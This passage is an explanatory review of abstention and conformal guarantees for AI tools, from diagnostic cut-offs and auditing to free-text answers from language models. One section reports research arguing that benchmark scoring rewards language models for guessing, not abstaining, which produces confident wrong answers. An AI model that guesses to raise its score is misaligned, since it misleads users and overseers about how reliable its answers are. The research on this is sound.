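| 15% | 76.8% | 14.8% | 113 |
| 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% | 64 |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% | 23 |
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 4 |

The early abstentions prevent the most errors. Going from the 25% limit to the 20% limit withholds just over 90 more answers per 1,000 images and prevents 66 errors. Going from 5% to 2% withholds about 230 more and prevents only 19. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's explanation that the slope of the curve relating errors to abstentions equals the probability of error at the cut-off. If the scores are calibrated and a designer raises the cut-off slightly from 0.80, 20% of the newly withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with only 5% when raising it slightly from 0.95.

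Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule has the same form whether the designer sets a penalty for abstaining, a maximum selective risk or a minimum answer rate. The tool answers when the expected loss from its answer is below a cut-off. The designer still needs a score that ranks cases by expected loss.

An ideal confidence score would rank every correct answer above every wrong one, so a model that is right 80% of the time could answer 80% of cases without error. Real models fall short of this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap to several causes, including photographs that are ambiguous to any observer, models that are too weak, and confidence scores that rank cases badly. It reports that temperature scaling, which is used to correct miscalibrated scores, hardly narrows the gap. If a tool answers the 400 highest-scoring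 photographs out of 1,000, rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves it answering the same 400. Calibration therefore matters to a designer who uses Chow's rule to set the cut-off, but it does little to improve the trade-off between answering more cases and making fewer errors.

The choice of confidence score can change the error rate substantially, even when the system answers the same share of cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the network's ordinary top score with one that runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much its output varies. When the network answered 60% of ImageNet images, its error rate was 10% with the top score and more than 20% with the variation score.

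### How a cut-off earns a guarantee

Lowering the cut-off until the observed error rate on past cases reaches 5% does not reliably keep the error rate on new cases within a 5% limit. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) simulated this method with 200 calibration cases. The tool exceeded the limit on new cases in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall. A cut-off with an observed error rate right at the limit has roughly an even chance of a true error rate above it, and searching for the lowest cut-off that passes favours those that passed by luck.

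Geifman and El-Yaniv instead count the errors among the held-out cases that the tool would answer, and work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Suppose the skin tool answers 400 of 1,000 held-out photographs and makes 8 errors, an observed rate of 2%. The upper bound b is the solution of

P(8 or fewer errors in 400 answers, if the true error rate is b) = 0.05,

which is about 3.6%. If the true rate were any higher, so few errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the selective risk is at most 3.6%, which is enough to support the claim that the tool is wrong in at most 5 of 100 answers.

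This guarantee accounts for an unlucky calibration set more directly than the basic conformal guarantee does, because the designer chooses the probability of getting one. If many hospitals each tested one fixed cut-off this way, at most 5% of them would get an error bound below their tool's true error rate.

The observed error rate must be below the limit for the upper bound to stay within it. With 400 answered cases, a 5% limit allows at most 12 errors, an observed rate of 3%. Very high cut-offs don't necessarily help, because they leave fewer answers to count. One error in 100 answers is an observed rate of only 1%, but the upper bound is 4.7%, higher than for 8 errors in 400. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found that the accuracy they could guarantee on images of skin lesions and tissue samples fell beyond a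 certain rate of abstention.

### Correcting for many attempts

The 3.6% bound is valid only if the designer chose the cut-off before looking at the 1,000 photographs. Usually the designer wants to try many cut-offs and keep the one with the highest answer rate. Each cut-off has up to a 5% chance of getting a bound that is too low, so if the designer tries 20, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be well above 5%. The designer is also likely to pick a cut-off whose bound is too low, because it will look better than it is.

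The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% chance that a bound fails among all the cut-offs tested. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the number of cut-offs small by halving the range of candidates at each step, so a search over 1,000 cases takes ten steps. Each bound then needs 99.5% confidence instead of 95%. For 8 errors in 400 answers, this raises the bound from 3.6% to about 4.6%, which is still within the 5% limit on the error rate.

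*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a general method. For each cut-off, the designer tests the hypothesis that the selective risk is above the limit by calculating the probability of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly at the limit. If that probability is small enough, the designer rejects the hypothesis and may use the cut-off. With 1,001 candidate cut-offs between 0 and 1, a Bonferroni correction would require a probability below 0.05/1,001, or about 0.00005.

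*Learn then Test* also offers a less demanding correction, fixed sequence testing. The designer orders the cut-offs in advance, usually from strictest to most lenient, and tests each in turn at the full 5% level, stopping at the first failure. The designer can use any cut-off that passed. A bad cut-off can be approved only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many cut-offs come later. The first cut-off tested shouldn't be so strict that it leaves fewer than 59 answered cases, because even with no errors, at least that many are needed to support a 5% error limit at 95% confidence.

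Zhou and Wang also tested corrected exact bounds. In their main simulations, where calibration and new cases were exchangeable, the corrected bounds never broke the limit, but often because the tool answered nothing. When the model was wrong in 30% of all cases, the exact bound gave no usable cut-off for a 5% or even a 10% limit. A tool that never answers can meet any limit on selective risk, so a guarantee means little without the answer rate.

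As with conformal sets, the guarantee does not hold when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Zhou and Wang calibrated a detector of AI-generated images on images from four generators and tested it on images from three others. With a 20% limit, the exact bound always failed when the new generators were the three hardest to detect, and never failed when they included at most one of those three. In a separate simulation with varied groups, setting the cut-off by the hardest calibration group nearly eliminated the failures but cut the share of cases answered from 62% to 2%. That cut-off still gives no guarantee for a group the designer has never seen.

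### Answering only when the set has one member

A tool that answers when its conformal set is a singleton and abstains otherwise may be right less than 90% of the time when it answers, even if the sets have 90% coverage. A designer who already has conformal sets therefore still needs an abstention rule with its own guarantee. Singletons are the clearest output a conformal method can give, and *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets specifically to produce more of them.

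With exactly 90% coverage and no empty sets, 100 of 1,000 prediction sets omit the true answer. If 700 of the sets are singletons, all 100 misses may be among them, leaving 600 correct answers out of 700. The accuracy of the answers the doctor sees can therefore be as low as about 86%.

With more than two possible answers this is the worst case, but with only two it is what must happen. A set that contains both "benign" and "malignant" can't be wrong, so every miss is a singleton or an empty set. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the formula

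error rate of singletons = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of singletons,

where ε is the overall rate of misses. Here it gives 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. Mehrtens and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 90% of the sets contain both labels and the other 10% are singletons, all of them wrong. The sets have 90% coverage, but every definite answer is an error.

Aiming for higher coverage doesn't reliably solve the problem. At 95% coverage there are only 50 misses in 1,000 cases, but the sets are also longer. If the number of singletons fell from 700 to 350, their error rate would still be 14%.

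A hospital can use the formula without knowing any diagnoses, because it only has to count singletons and empty sets. If 1,000 new two-label cases produce 700 singletons and 20 empty sets at a 90% target, the estimated error rate among singletons is (100 − 20)/700, or about 11%. This assumes that the true miss rate across all cases is 10%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues criticise earlier papers for using incorrect formulas, or for ignoring how much the miss rate can vary from one calibration set to another.

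In practice, singletons are often more accurate than the overall coverage, as Mehrtens and colleagues found for skin lesions. They attribute this to the model's confidence scores rather than to the conformal method, and recommend instead choosing a cut-off with a guarantee on selective risk. A designer also cannot simply count each abstention as an empty set and apply the usual coverage target. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) notes that a 10% limit on misses would then apply to errors and abstentions combined, so a tool that abstained on more than 10% of cases would exceed it even if it made no errors.

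A tool can also combine prediction sets with abstention. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes one that shows short sets and abstains when a set exceeds a chosen length. The sets it shows need their own coverage guarantee, which *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) aims to provide.

Other designs abstain because a case looks unfamiliar rather than ambiguous. A photograph of a rare rash, for example, may be unlike anything in the training data, and a model can be confidently wrong about it. *Learn then Test* applies this approach to a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten categories. The tool abstained when a separate detector judged a picture to be out-of-distribution, and otherwise showed a set of possible categories. The researchers limited false alarms to 5% of ordinary pictures, and sets without the correct category to 1% of those shown. The detector also caught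 more than 99% of a batch of ImageNet pictures, but the guarantee doesn't cover how often it recognises unfamiliar pictures.

### Learning to defer

All these rules depend only on the model, but the value of an abstention depends on what the doctor will do with the case. Suppose the doctor is right about half the time on photographs like the telehealth one, which the tool scores 0.55 for a mole. If that score is accurate, the tool is slightly more likely to be right than the doctor, but its answer is withheld because the score is below the 0.80 cut-off. For another photograph the tool might score 0.85 for a wart, and its answer would be shown even though this doctor recognises warts 95% of the time.

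Learning to defer takes the person's skill into account. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how to train a classifier together with a "rejector", which determines whether a case goes to the expert. Both are trained on past cases that include the true answer and the expert's decision. Later versions choose among several experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a penalty for consulting each one, much like Chow's penalty for abstaining.

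"Consistent" here means that as training gets closer to its ideal result, the system's decisions approach the best possible ones. Consistency is useful for designing a training method, but it doesn't establish how often a particular hospital's system will be wrong. The method also needs many recorded decisions by the person who will receive the cases. Those records may not represent a new doctor with different strengths, or the same doctor after improving. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changing experts and people's trust in the system among the problems for later work.

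In many of these systems the model's answer is final unless it defers, whereas the telehealth doctor makes every decision. But researchers usually evaluate both arrangements in the same way. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Researchers collect decisions from people and from the model separately on the same cases, then simulate the team by using the model's answer where it would have answered and the person's recorded decision where it would have abstained.

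*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used this procedure to choose a deferral rule for detecting whether an animal was present in wildlife photographs. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 99.4%. These figures come from labels that volunteers had given earlier, without any AI involved.

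This method can compare thousands of cut-offs using one set of recorded decisions, whereas a live test would need new participants for each. But it assumes that people who are told the AI has abstained will decide exactly as they would have alone. The message suggests that the case is difficult, which could make them more careful or more hesitant. Bondi and colleagues and Jabbour and colleagues both later tested the assumption and found that it can fail.

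A small drop in a doctor's accuracy on withheld cases can cancel the benefit of a tool that abstains. Suppose a doctor working alone is right on 380 of the 400 photographs that the skin tool answers and 420 of the 600 that it withholds, for a total of 800 out of 1,000. If the doctor follows the tool whenever it answers, the 380 rises to 392 and the simulated total to 812. The gain is small because the tool mostly answers cases that the doctor already finds easy. If the abstention message lowered the doctor's accuracy on the withheld photographs from 70% to 68%, the doctor would get 12 more of them wrong and the gain would disappear.

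## Sets and abstention for free-text answers from language models

The skin tool chooses among five conditions, so its designer can score each one and compare the scores with a threshold. A patient might instead describe the mole to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. Testoni and Calixto (2025) explain in *Mind the Gap* that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can score them all to decide which belong in a set.

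Many of these answers also mean the same thing. A set containing "probably a benign mole" and "most likely a harmless mole" is no more informative than either answer alone. The designer also needs a way to judge whether a free-text answer is right, since it will rarely match the reference answer word for word.

Confidence is also harder to measure. A language model assigns a probability to each word, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. But a 20-word answer whose words each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of only 0.12, and much of the remaining probability may belong to other wordings of the same answer. Designers can instead ask the model how sure it is, or run it several times and check whether the answers agree, which can differ because the model picks its words partly at random.

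Testoni and Calixto compared such measures for ten language models on 1,810 medical exam questions. Semantic entropy performed best overall. It groups ten answers to the same question by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Grouping was easy in this test because the models had to pick one of four options. With free text, another model usually has to do the grouping, and it can make mistakes.

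### Sampling until the set holds an acceptable answer

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build a prediction set without going through every possible answer. The system draws answers from the model one at a time:

1. Draw a new answer.
2. Discard it if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
3. Estimate how likely the set is to contain an acceptable answer. Stop if this estimate is high enough, and otherwise draw again, up to a maximum of 20 draws.

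This requires three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping. The designer tries many combinations on calibration prompts with known answers and uses the *Learn then Test* method to select those that meet the coverage target. For a 90% target at 95% confidence, a combination tested on its own passes if at most 12 of 200 calibration prompts have no acceptable answer in their sets. The method guarantees, with 95% probability over the choice of calibration prompts, that at least 90% of new sets will contain at least one acceptable answer, but it doesn't identify which answers are acceptable.

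Suppose each draw has a 40% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. Four draws all fail 13% of the time and five all fail 8%, so a 90% target takes five draws. If the chance is only 10% per draw, even 20 draws all fail 12% of the time, which misses the target, and the calibration step will most likely find no safe combination. With fixed labels, by contrast, even a tool with a poor model can always meet its target by listing every label.

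Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average share of sets without an acceptable answer never exceeded the chosen limit. On the trivia questions, stopping rules that used the model's own probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half as large as those produced by drawing a fixed number of answers.

These results depend on what counts as acceptable. A trivia answer had to match a reference answer exactly, apart from details such as punctuation. An X-ray report was acceptable if a separate program extracted the same 14 labels from it as from the radiologist's report. A news summary had to reach a minimum score on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

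They also used ROUGE-L in an extension that picks out individual sentences likely to be correct. A sentence in an X-ray report counted as correct if it scored at least 0.4 against some sentence in the radiologist's report. By that standard, "There is mild edema" would count as correct if the radiologist had written "There is no edema", because the two sentences score 0.75. The guarantee would still hold mathematically, but it would apply to word overlap rather than to whether the finding is correct.

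*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proves that answers passing a threshold of 0.9 are good at least 90% of the time, assuming that the product of the model's step-by-step scores is the true probability that the answer is good. This guarantee about individual answers is closer to what a reader wants, but it requires a much stronger assumption than exchangeability.

### Deleting claims until the rest are correct

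A doctor may not want to read five versions of the same report. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, argue that sets of texts are hard to interpret and act on. They propose showing one answer with its doubtful claims removed. Removing claims makes the answer vaguer, and they treat a vaguer answer as a larger prediction set because it is compatible with more possible truths.

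The system uses GPT-4 to write an answer and split it into separate claims. It then has GPT-4 write five alternative answers and counts how many of them contain each claim. For every calibration question, a person marks the wrong claims, and the designer records the highest count among them. The designer then sets the threshold from these recorded counts using the usual conformal ranking.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions and the target is 80%. The threshold is the eighth smallest of the nine recorded counts, because (9 + 1) × 0.80 = 8. If the counts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the threshold is 3, and the system keeps only claims that appear in more than three alternatives. An answer about seborrhoeic keratosis might then be cut as follows:

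| Claim | Alternatives containing it | Correct? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a harmless growth | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| It becomes more common with age | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| A doctor can freeze it off | 3 | Yes | No |
| It spreads by touch | 2 | No | No |

The system guarantees that at least 80% of the shortened answers contain no wrong claims. The guarantee does not limit how many correct claims the system deletes, and an empty answer counts as correct. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that the quality of what remains depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones and on how many false claims the model originally made.

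Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 biographies, 50 search-engine questions and 50 mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. Only 25–30% of GPT-4's biographies were free of wrong claims, and deleting about half of the claims raised this to about 80%. For the search questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to about 93%. The results varied between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, because each threshold came from only 25 questions.

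Deletion can also change what an answer conveys. When asked about "John Estes", GPT-4 listed four people with that name and said it needed more information to tell which one the user meant. The shortened answer described only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. Everything in it was true, but a reader asking about someone else would no longer see that the name was ambiguous.

In mathematics, later steps often depend on earlier ones. When GPT-4 tried to add i^5, i^−25 and i^45, where i is the square root of −1, it got the middle term wrong. The system removed the error and kept the correct working for the other two terms, which left the reader without a solution. In other problems, it could keep a correct conclusion but delete the step that justified it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that Mohri and Hashimoto require only that the truth support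 each remaining claim, and it also requires the claims to form a coherent argument.

### Abstaining when the answers disagree

A simpler option is to show the whole answer or nothing. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024), the model writes one main answer and ten others, then judges how many of the ten match the main answer. The system abstains if too few match.

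To find the cut-off, the designer counts the wrong answers that the system would show on n calibration questions, and picks the lowest cut-off for which

(wrong answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 questions and a limit of 10%, the system may show at most nine wrong answers. Suppose the designer considers three cut-offs:

| Matches required | Questions answered | Wrong answers shown | (Wrong + 1) / 100 |
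|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85 | 15 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 60 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 40 | 4 | 0.05 |

The designer picks six, and the method then guarantees that the system will give wrong answers to at most 10% of new questions, averaged over possible calibration sets.

This 10% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so it is not the selective risk. In the example, 9 of the 60 answers shown (15%) are wrong. A user who sees "error rate at most 10%" beside an answer will probably take it to apply to the answers that appear. The proof needs a measure that never increases when the cut-off is raised. Selective risk can increase, which is partly why the paper uses the share of all questions instead.

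One test of the method used Google's Gemini Pro on 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere, given a list of sightings. With a 10% limit on wrong answers and 3,200 calibration questions, the system answered 6.5% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 11.2%, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong (its selective risk). Counting matches worked much better than using the probability of the whole answer on these puzzles, which often produce long answers. The two did about equally well on short trivia answers.

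The guarantee again depends on who or what decides that an answer is wrong. One common measure of word overlap misjudged 45 of 100 puzzle answers. The researchers therefore had the model compare answers with the reference, and adjusted its threshold until it wrongly accepted or rejected four in 100. They calculated that the true error rate could still be about five points higher than the measured one, so a 10% limit could allow about 15% errors.

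The method also can't catch an error that the model makes every time, so if all ten alternatives repeat the same false claim, the system shows it. Even a well-chosen cut-off may affect users differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found that abstention made self-perceived experts more willing to accept an AI's advice but tended to make other people less willing.

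### A guaranteed list with an unguaranteed commentary

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by applying the guarantee to a fixed list of answers and using free text only to discuss them. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfGuide, a system that does this for chest X-rays. A classifier scores 14 labels, such as fluid around the lungs, and a conformal method picks which to flag. A second model, which can read both images and text, then writes arguments for and against each flagged label, and the doctor decides.

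An X-ray can have several correct labels, so the method limits the average share of them that the list omits. Banerjee and colleagues set this limit at 45%. On 500 test images the list omitted 43%, which meets the limit but is a poor safeguard against missed findings, especially because the doctor in this design reviews only the flagged labels. A limit of 10–15% would have required flagging between 11 and 12 of the 14 labels on average, which would rule out very few. They chose 45% because the results changed little around that value, which may be a reason to expect stable performance but doesn't show that doctors can tolerate so many omissions.

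In the main experiment, other AI models stood in for the doctor. With GPT-4o-mini in this role, 44% of accepted labels were correct, up from 25% for the raw list, but the share of true labels found fell from 65% to 59%. The written arguments helped a little overall compared with giving the simulated doctor only the image. But for collapsed lungs, the list had flagged eight of the nine true cases, and both simulated doctors rejected all eight after reading the arguments. The guarantee does not cover the arguments or the final decision. Only two real clinicians tried the system, making 15 decisions each, so its effect on doctors is still unknown.

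### Why new prompts may not resemble the old ones

The conformal guarantees in this section assume that new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts. A hospital that uses a model only to draft chest X-ray reports can reasonably assume this, because next month's patients will probably be much like last month's. The developer of a general chatbot has much less reason to assume it, because users can ask about anything and may ask different things once they find out what the chatbot does well. For example, a threshold calibrated on 50 biographies has no guarantee for questions about tax law.

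A model's accuracy can vary greatly with the subject of the question. In Testoni and Calixto's tests, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model answered 93% of clinical psychology questions correctly but only 34% of questions on speech and language pathology, where guessing would get 25%. If the share of speech and language pathology questions grew, the overall error rate would rise even with the same model and threshold. A separate threshold for each subject would help, as it does for groups of patients, but the designer of a general chatbot can hardly list every subject in advance.

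Conversations add another problem, because what a user types next depends on what the model has written. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) deals with a similar problem in robotics, where each choice affects what the robot's camera sees next. It treats a whole task as a single calibration case and scores it by its worst step. The same approach could work for chatbots, but a hospital with 1,000 messages in 100 conversations would then have only 100 calibration cases. The hospital would still have to assume that future conversations resemble past ones.

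### Scoring that rewards guessing

These methods all add a threshold from outside the model, but a language model can also write "I don't know" without one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers discourage this by how they test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

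Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. The second model scores 64 to the first's 60, but it also gives 36 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then gains by answering if

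p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. This is Chow's rule, with the cost of errors written into the exam instructions. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the abstaining model still scores 60 but the guesser falls to 64 − 3 × 36 = −44.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of abstention on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer seeking a higher leaderboard rank would have reason to leave it out. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the same technique improved every model's score. Without the technique, all four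 models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The arithmetic is convincing, and the experiment shows that the choice of scoring can reverse which system scores better. The experiment doesn't show how much models guess because developers try to raise test scores, or whether developers would build more cautious models if the tests changed. Some models already abstain fairly often despite the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than its o4-mini on the same questions, though o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy because it answered nearly all of them.

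Figures for 2026 models also vary widely. The website Live in the Future lists "hallucination rates" of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not get right, so GPT-5.5 abstained on about 14% of those questions, Gemini on 50% and Claude on 64%. The site also lists 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5, so the 86% cannot be a share of all questions. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the site is a secondary source and its accuracy figures look doubtful. Newer models have since replaced all three.

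## What an outsider can check, and how a valid display can still mislead

An auditor can test the skin tool's stated coverage by counting how often its sets miss the true diagnosis. But even when the stated coverage is accurate, the sets can give the doctor almost no information, or the errors can be concentrated in cases that nobody counts separately.

### Counting the misses

The audit depends on a log that nobody can edit afterwards.

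1. Before the first case, the auditor writes down the claim, the version of the tool and the number of cases to audit.
2. For every case, the auditor receives the prediction set, or a note that the tool abstained, before anyone knows the diagnosis.
3. Once the diagnoses arrive, the auditor counts the sets that omit the true condition.
4. The auditor compares this count with what chance would produce if the claim were true.

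Suppose the manufacturer claims 95% coverage, and 38 of 500 sets omit the true condition. The auditor would expect 25. If each set independently had a 5% chance of missing, the standard deviation of the count would be √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.9. The 38 misses are therefore about 2.7 standard deviations above the expected 25, and 38 or more would occur less than 1% of the time.

This is slightly unfair to the manufacturer, because all 500 sets share a threshold from one calibration set, which may have been unrepresentative by chance. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) gives the exact distribution of the number of misses when this chance variation is included. With 1,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation rises from 4.9 to 6.0. The 38 misses are then about 2.2 standard deviations above the expected number, which would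 happen by chance roughly 2.5% of the time.

Which figure to use depends on what the auditor wants to know. A hospital deciding whether to keep the tool should use 2.7, because it cares about the threshold the tool actually has. The count suggests that long-run coverage is between 90% and 94.5%, whatever the cause. Someone who suspects the manufacturer of not following the method should use 2.2, because a manufacturer who followed it could still have drawn an unlucky calibration set. Auditing more cases would not rule out that possibility. With 1,000 calibration cases, long-run coverage varies by about 0.7 percentage points from one calibration set to another. By Marques's calculations, a designer needs 1,806 calibration cases to be 95% sure that long-run coverage will be within one point of a 95% target.

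Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. If the auditor fails any tool with 38 or more misses, a tool with a true coverage of 93% will still pass about two times in three.

An outsider also can't tell from a failed audit alone what went wrong. Bellotti and Zhao point out that the guarantee depends on error-free code as well as exchangeable cases, so designers need to test coverage even when they have a proof. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a check that helps distinguish coding errors from a lack of exchangeability. Someone with access to the nonconformity scores pools the old and new cases, splits them at random at least 100 times, and recalculates the threshold and coverage for each split. Random splitting makes the cases exchangeable, so average coverage should be close to 95%. If it isn't, the code is probably wrong. If average coverage is close to 95% but the original log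 still shows too many misses, the new patients probably differ from the old ones.

An auditor who checks the count every day and stops at the first bad result will raise too many false alarms. Bellotti and Zhao recommend tests designed for continuous monitoring, which track the money of an imaginary gambler who bets against exchangeability at fair odds. If the cases are exchangeable, the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The auditor can therefore check as often as necessary and raise the alarm if the money reaches that level.

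The audit of an abstaining tool is similar, but the error rate covers only the cases the tool answers. Suppose the manufacturer claims a selective risk of at most 5%, and the tool answers 400 of 1,000 cases and gets 30 wrong. At a 5% error rate the auditor would expect 20 errors, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so 30 is 2.3 standard deviations above the expected number. The auditor should also record the answer rate and the withheld answers, which can show whether the tool had good reason to abstain.

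### Confidence scores can be audited too

An outsider can prove probability forecasts wrong, as well as prediction sets. Bellotti and Zhao imagine a weather service that gives a 70–80% chance of rain on 50 days. If the forecasts average 75%, rain on 38 of those days would be about right, but rain on only 20 would be 5.7 standard deviations below the expected number. It is therefore unfair to compare conformal sets with raw confidence scores that nobody has recalibrated or tested.

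Conformal sets still have an advantage before the audit, because their guarantee holds for any model if the cases are exchangeable. Temperature scaling has no such guarantee, and it adjusts only one number, so it can't fix a model that is overconfident about warts and underconfident about melanomas.

Confidence scores also take more data to calibrate fully, and Hullman and colleagues note that the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of classes, here the possible conditions. If the scores must total 1 and each is rounded to the nearest tenth, two conditions have 11 possible combinations of scores, five have 1,001 and ten have 92,378. At 100 cases per combination, an auditor would need 1,100 cases for two conditions and more than nine million for ten. The problem remains even though many combinations would never occur in practice. To check prediction sets, the auditor only has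 to record whether each one contained the true condition, however many conditions there are.

This comparison favours sets partly because coverage is a much weaker claim. A manufacturer could make a similarly weak claim about scores, such as that the top answer's score is calibrated, and the auditor could test it with ten bins, however many conditions there are.

A set also doesn't show how likely each condition in it is. Hullman and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, when the stakes are bounded, the expected calibration error limits how much a person can lose by treating the scores as correct probabilities. Coverage provides no such limit, because it doesn't determine what a person should do with a set of several answers. A hospital with enough data to check the scores may therefore have good reason to show them, perhaps alongside the set.

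### Full coverage, little information

The simplest way to pass a coverage audit without informing anyone is to list every condition 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this rule has exactly 90% coverage for every possible case. It would therefore pass even a perfect test of conditional coverage, which real conformal methods generally fail.

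A chart of set lengths exposes the useless rule, because each of its sets lists either every condition or none. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend such a chart, but warn that a wide spread of lengths doesn't prove that hard cases get the long sets. The useless rule has the widest spread possible. The auditor should therefore check whether sets are longer where the model's top answer is more often wrong. Submitting the same photograph several times would also help, since the rule would sometimes list every condition and sometimes none.

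Real tools can have a milder form of this problem. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports that, on a breast cancer dataset, almost 19% of one method's sets were empty and none contained both possible labels. The remaining sets each gave one label, which was almost always right. That could be quite useful to a doctor who treats an empty set as an abstention. But the doctor could not tell from the coverage figure alone that the method had given no answer for nearly a fifth of the cases, so designers should report that share separately.

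A tool can also guarantee coverage by including a catch-all answer. If the skin tool adds "or any other condition" to a set, the set can't be wrong. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) uses such a catch-all for generative models, whose possible answers nobody can list in full, but penalises its use because it is uninformative. An auditor can count how often the catch-all appears and recalculate coverage using only the named conditions.

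A more targeted trick is to pad the sets with an answer that the designer wants people to consider. For example, a manufacturer that also sells a melanoma test could add melanoma to every set. This can't lower coverage, so the claim of "at least 95%" remains true. But when there are no ties between scores, the conformal method exceeds its target coverage by very little on average, so too few misses are also suspicious. If 25 misses are expected, a count of 8 would be 2.8 standard deviations too low, even after allowing for chance variation in a 1,000-case calibration set.

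With the scores and the threshold, the auditor can rebuild each set. Any condition in the displayed set that scored below the threshold must have been added by some other rule. Without the scores, the auditor can still count how often each condition appears and how often it turns out to be the diagnosis. If melanoma is in 700 of 1,000 sets but only 30 of those patients have it, the doctor should at least know. This doesn't prove manipulation, because a separate, stricter coverage target for melanoma could have the same effect. The designer needs to declare that target in advance so that the auditor can tell whether melanoma was included so often out of caution or to sell something.

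### Easy cases can hide hard ones

An auditor who counts only total misses can overlook the uneven coverage described earlier, which may arise without any intent to deceive. Bellotti and Zhao give an example in which a tool with a 90% target covers 94% of men and 85% of women. With 500 patients of each sex, that is 30 misses among the men and 75 among the women. The total of 105 is only half a standard deviation above the expected 100, but the 75 misses among the women are 3.7 standard deviations above the expected 50.

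Bellotti and Zhao found the same pattern in real images of skin lesions. Overall coverage was close to the target. It was above the target for ordinary moles in women aged 40 or under, but well below it for benign keratosis in men over 70 and in women aged 41 to 55. An auditor can find such groups once the diagnoses are known, but the tool can't identify them beforehand because membership depends partly on the diagnosis.

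If the log contains no facts about the patients, the auditor can instead group the cases by how many conditions each set lists and calculate coverage for each group. The doctor can also use these results to judge how far to rely on a set that lists only one condition. But this grouping doesn't help if all the sets are the same length.

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader search that doesn't require the auditor to guess the groups. The auditor trains a second model to predict, from the patient's details, whether the set will contain the true answer. If coverage is 90% for everyone, no model can do better in the long run than predicting a 90% chance every time. If the second model does better than that on cases it was not trained on, this is evidence that coverage is uneven.

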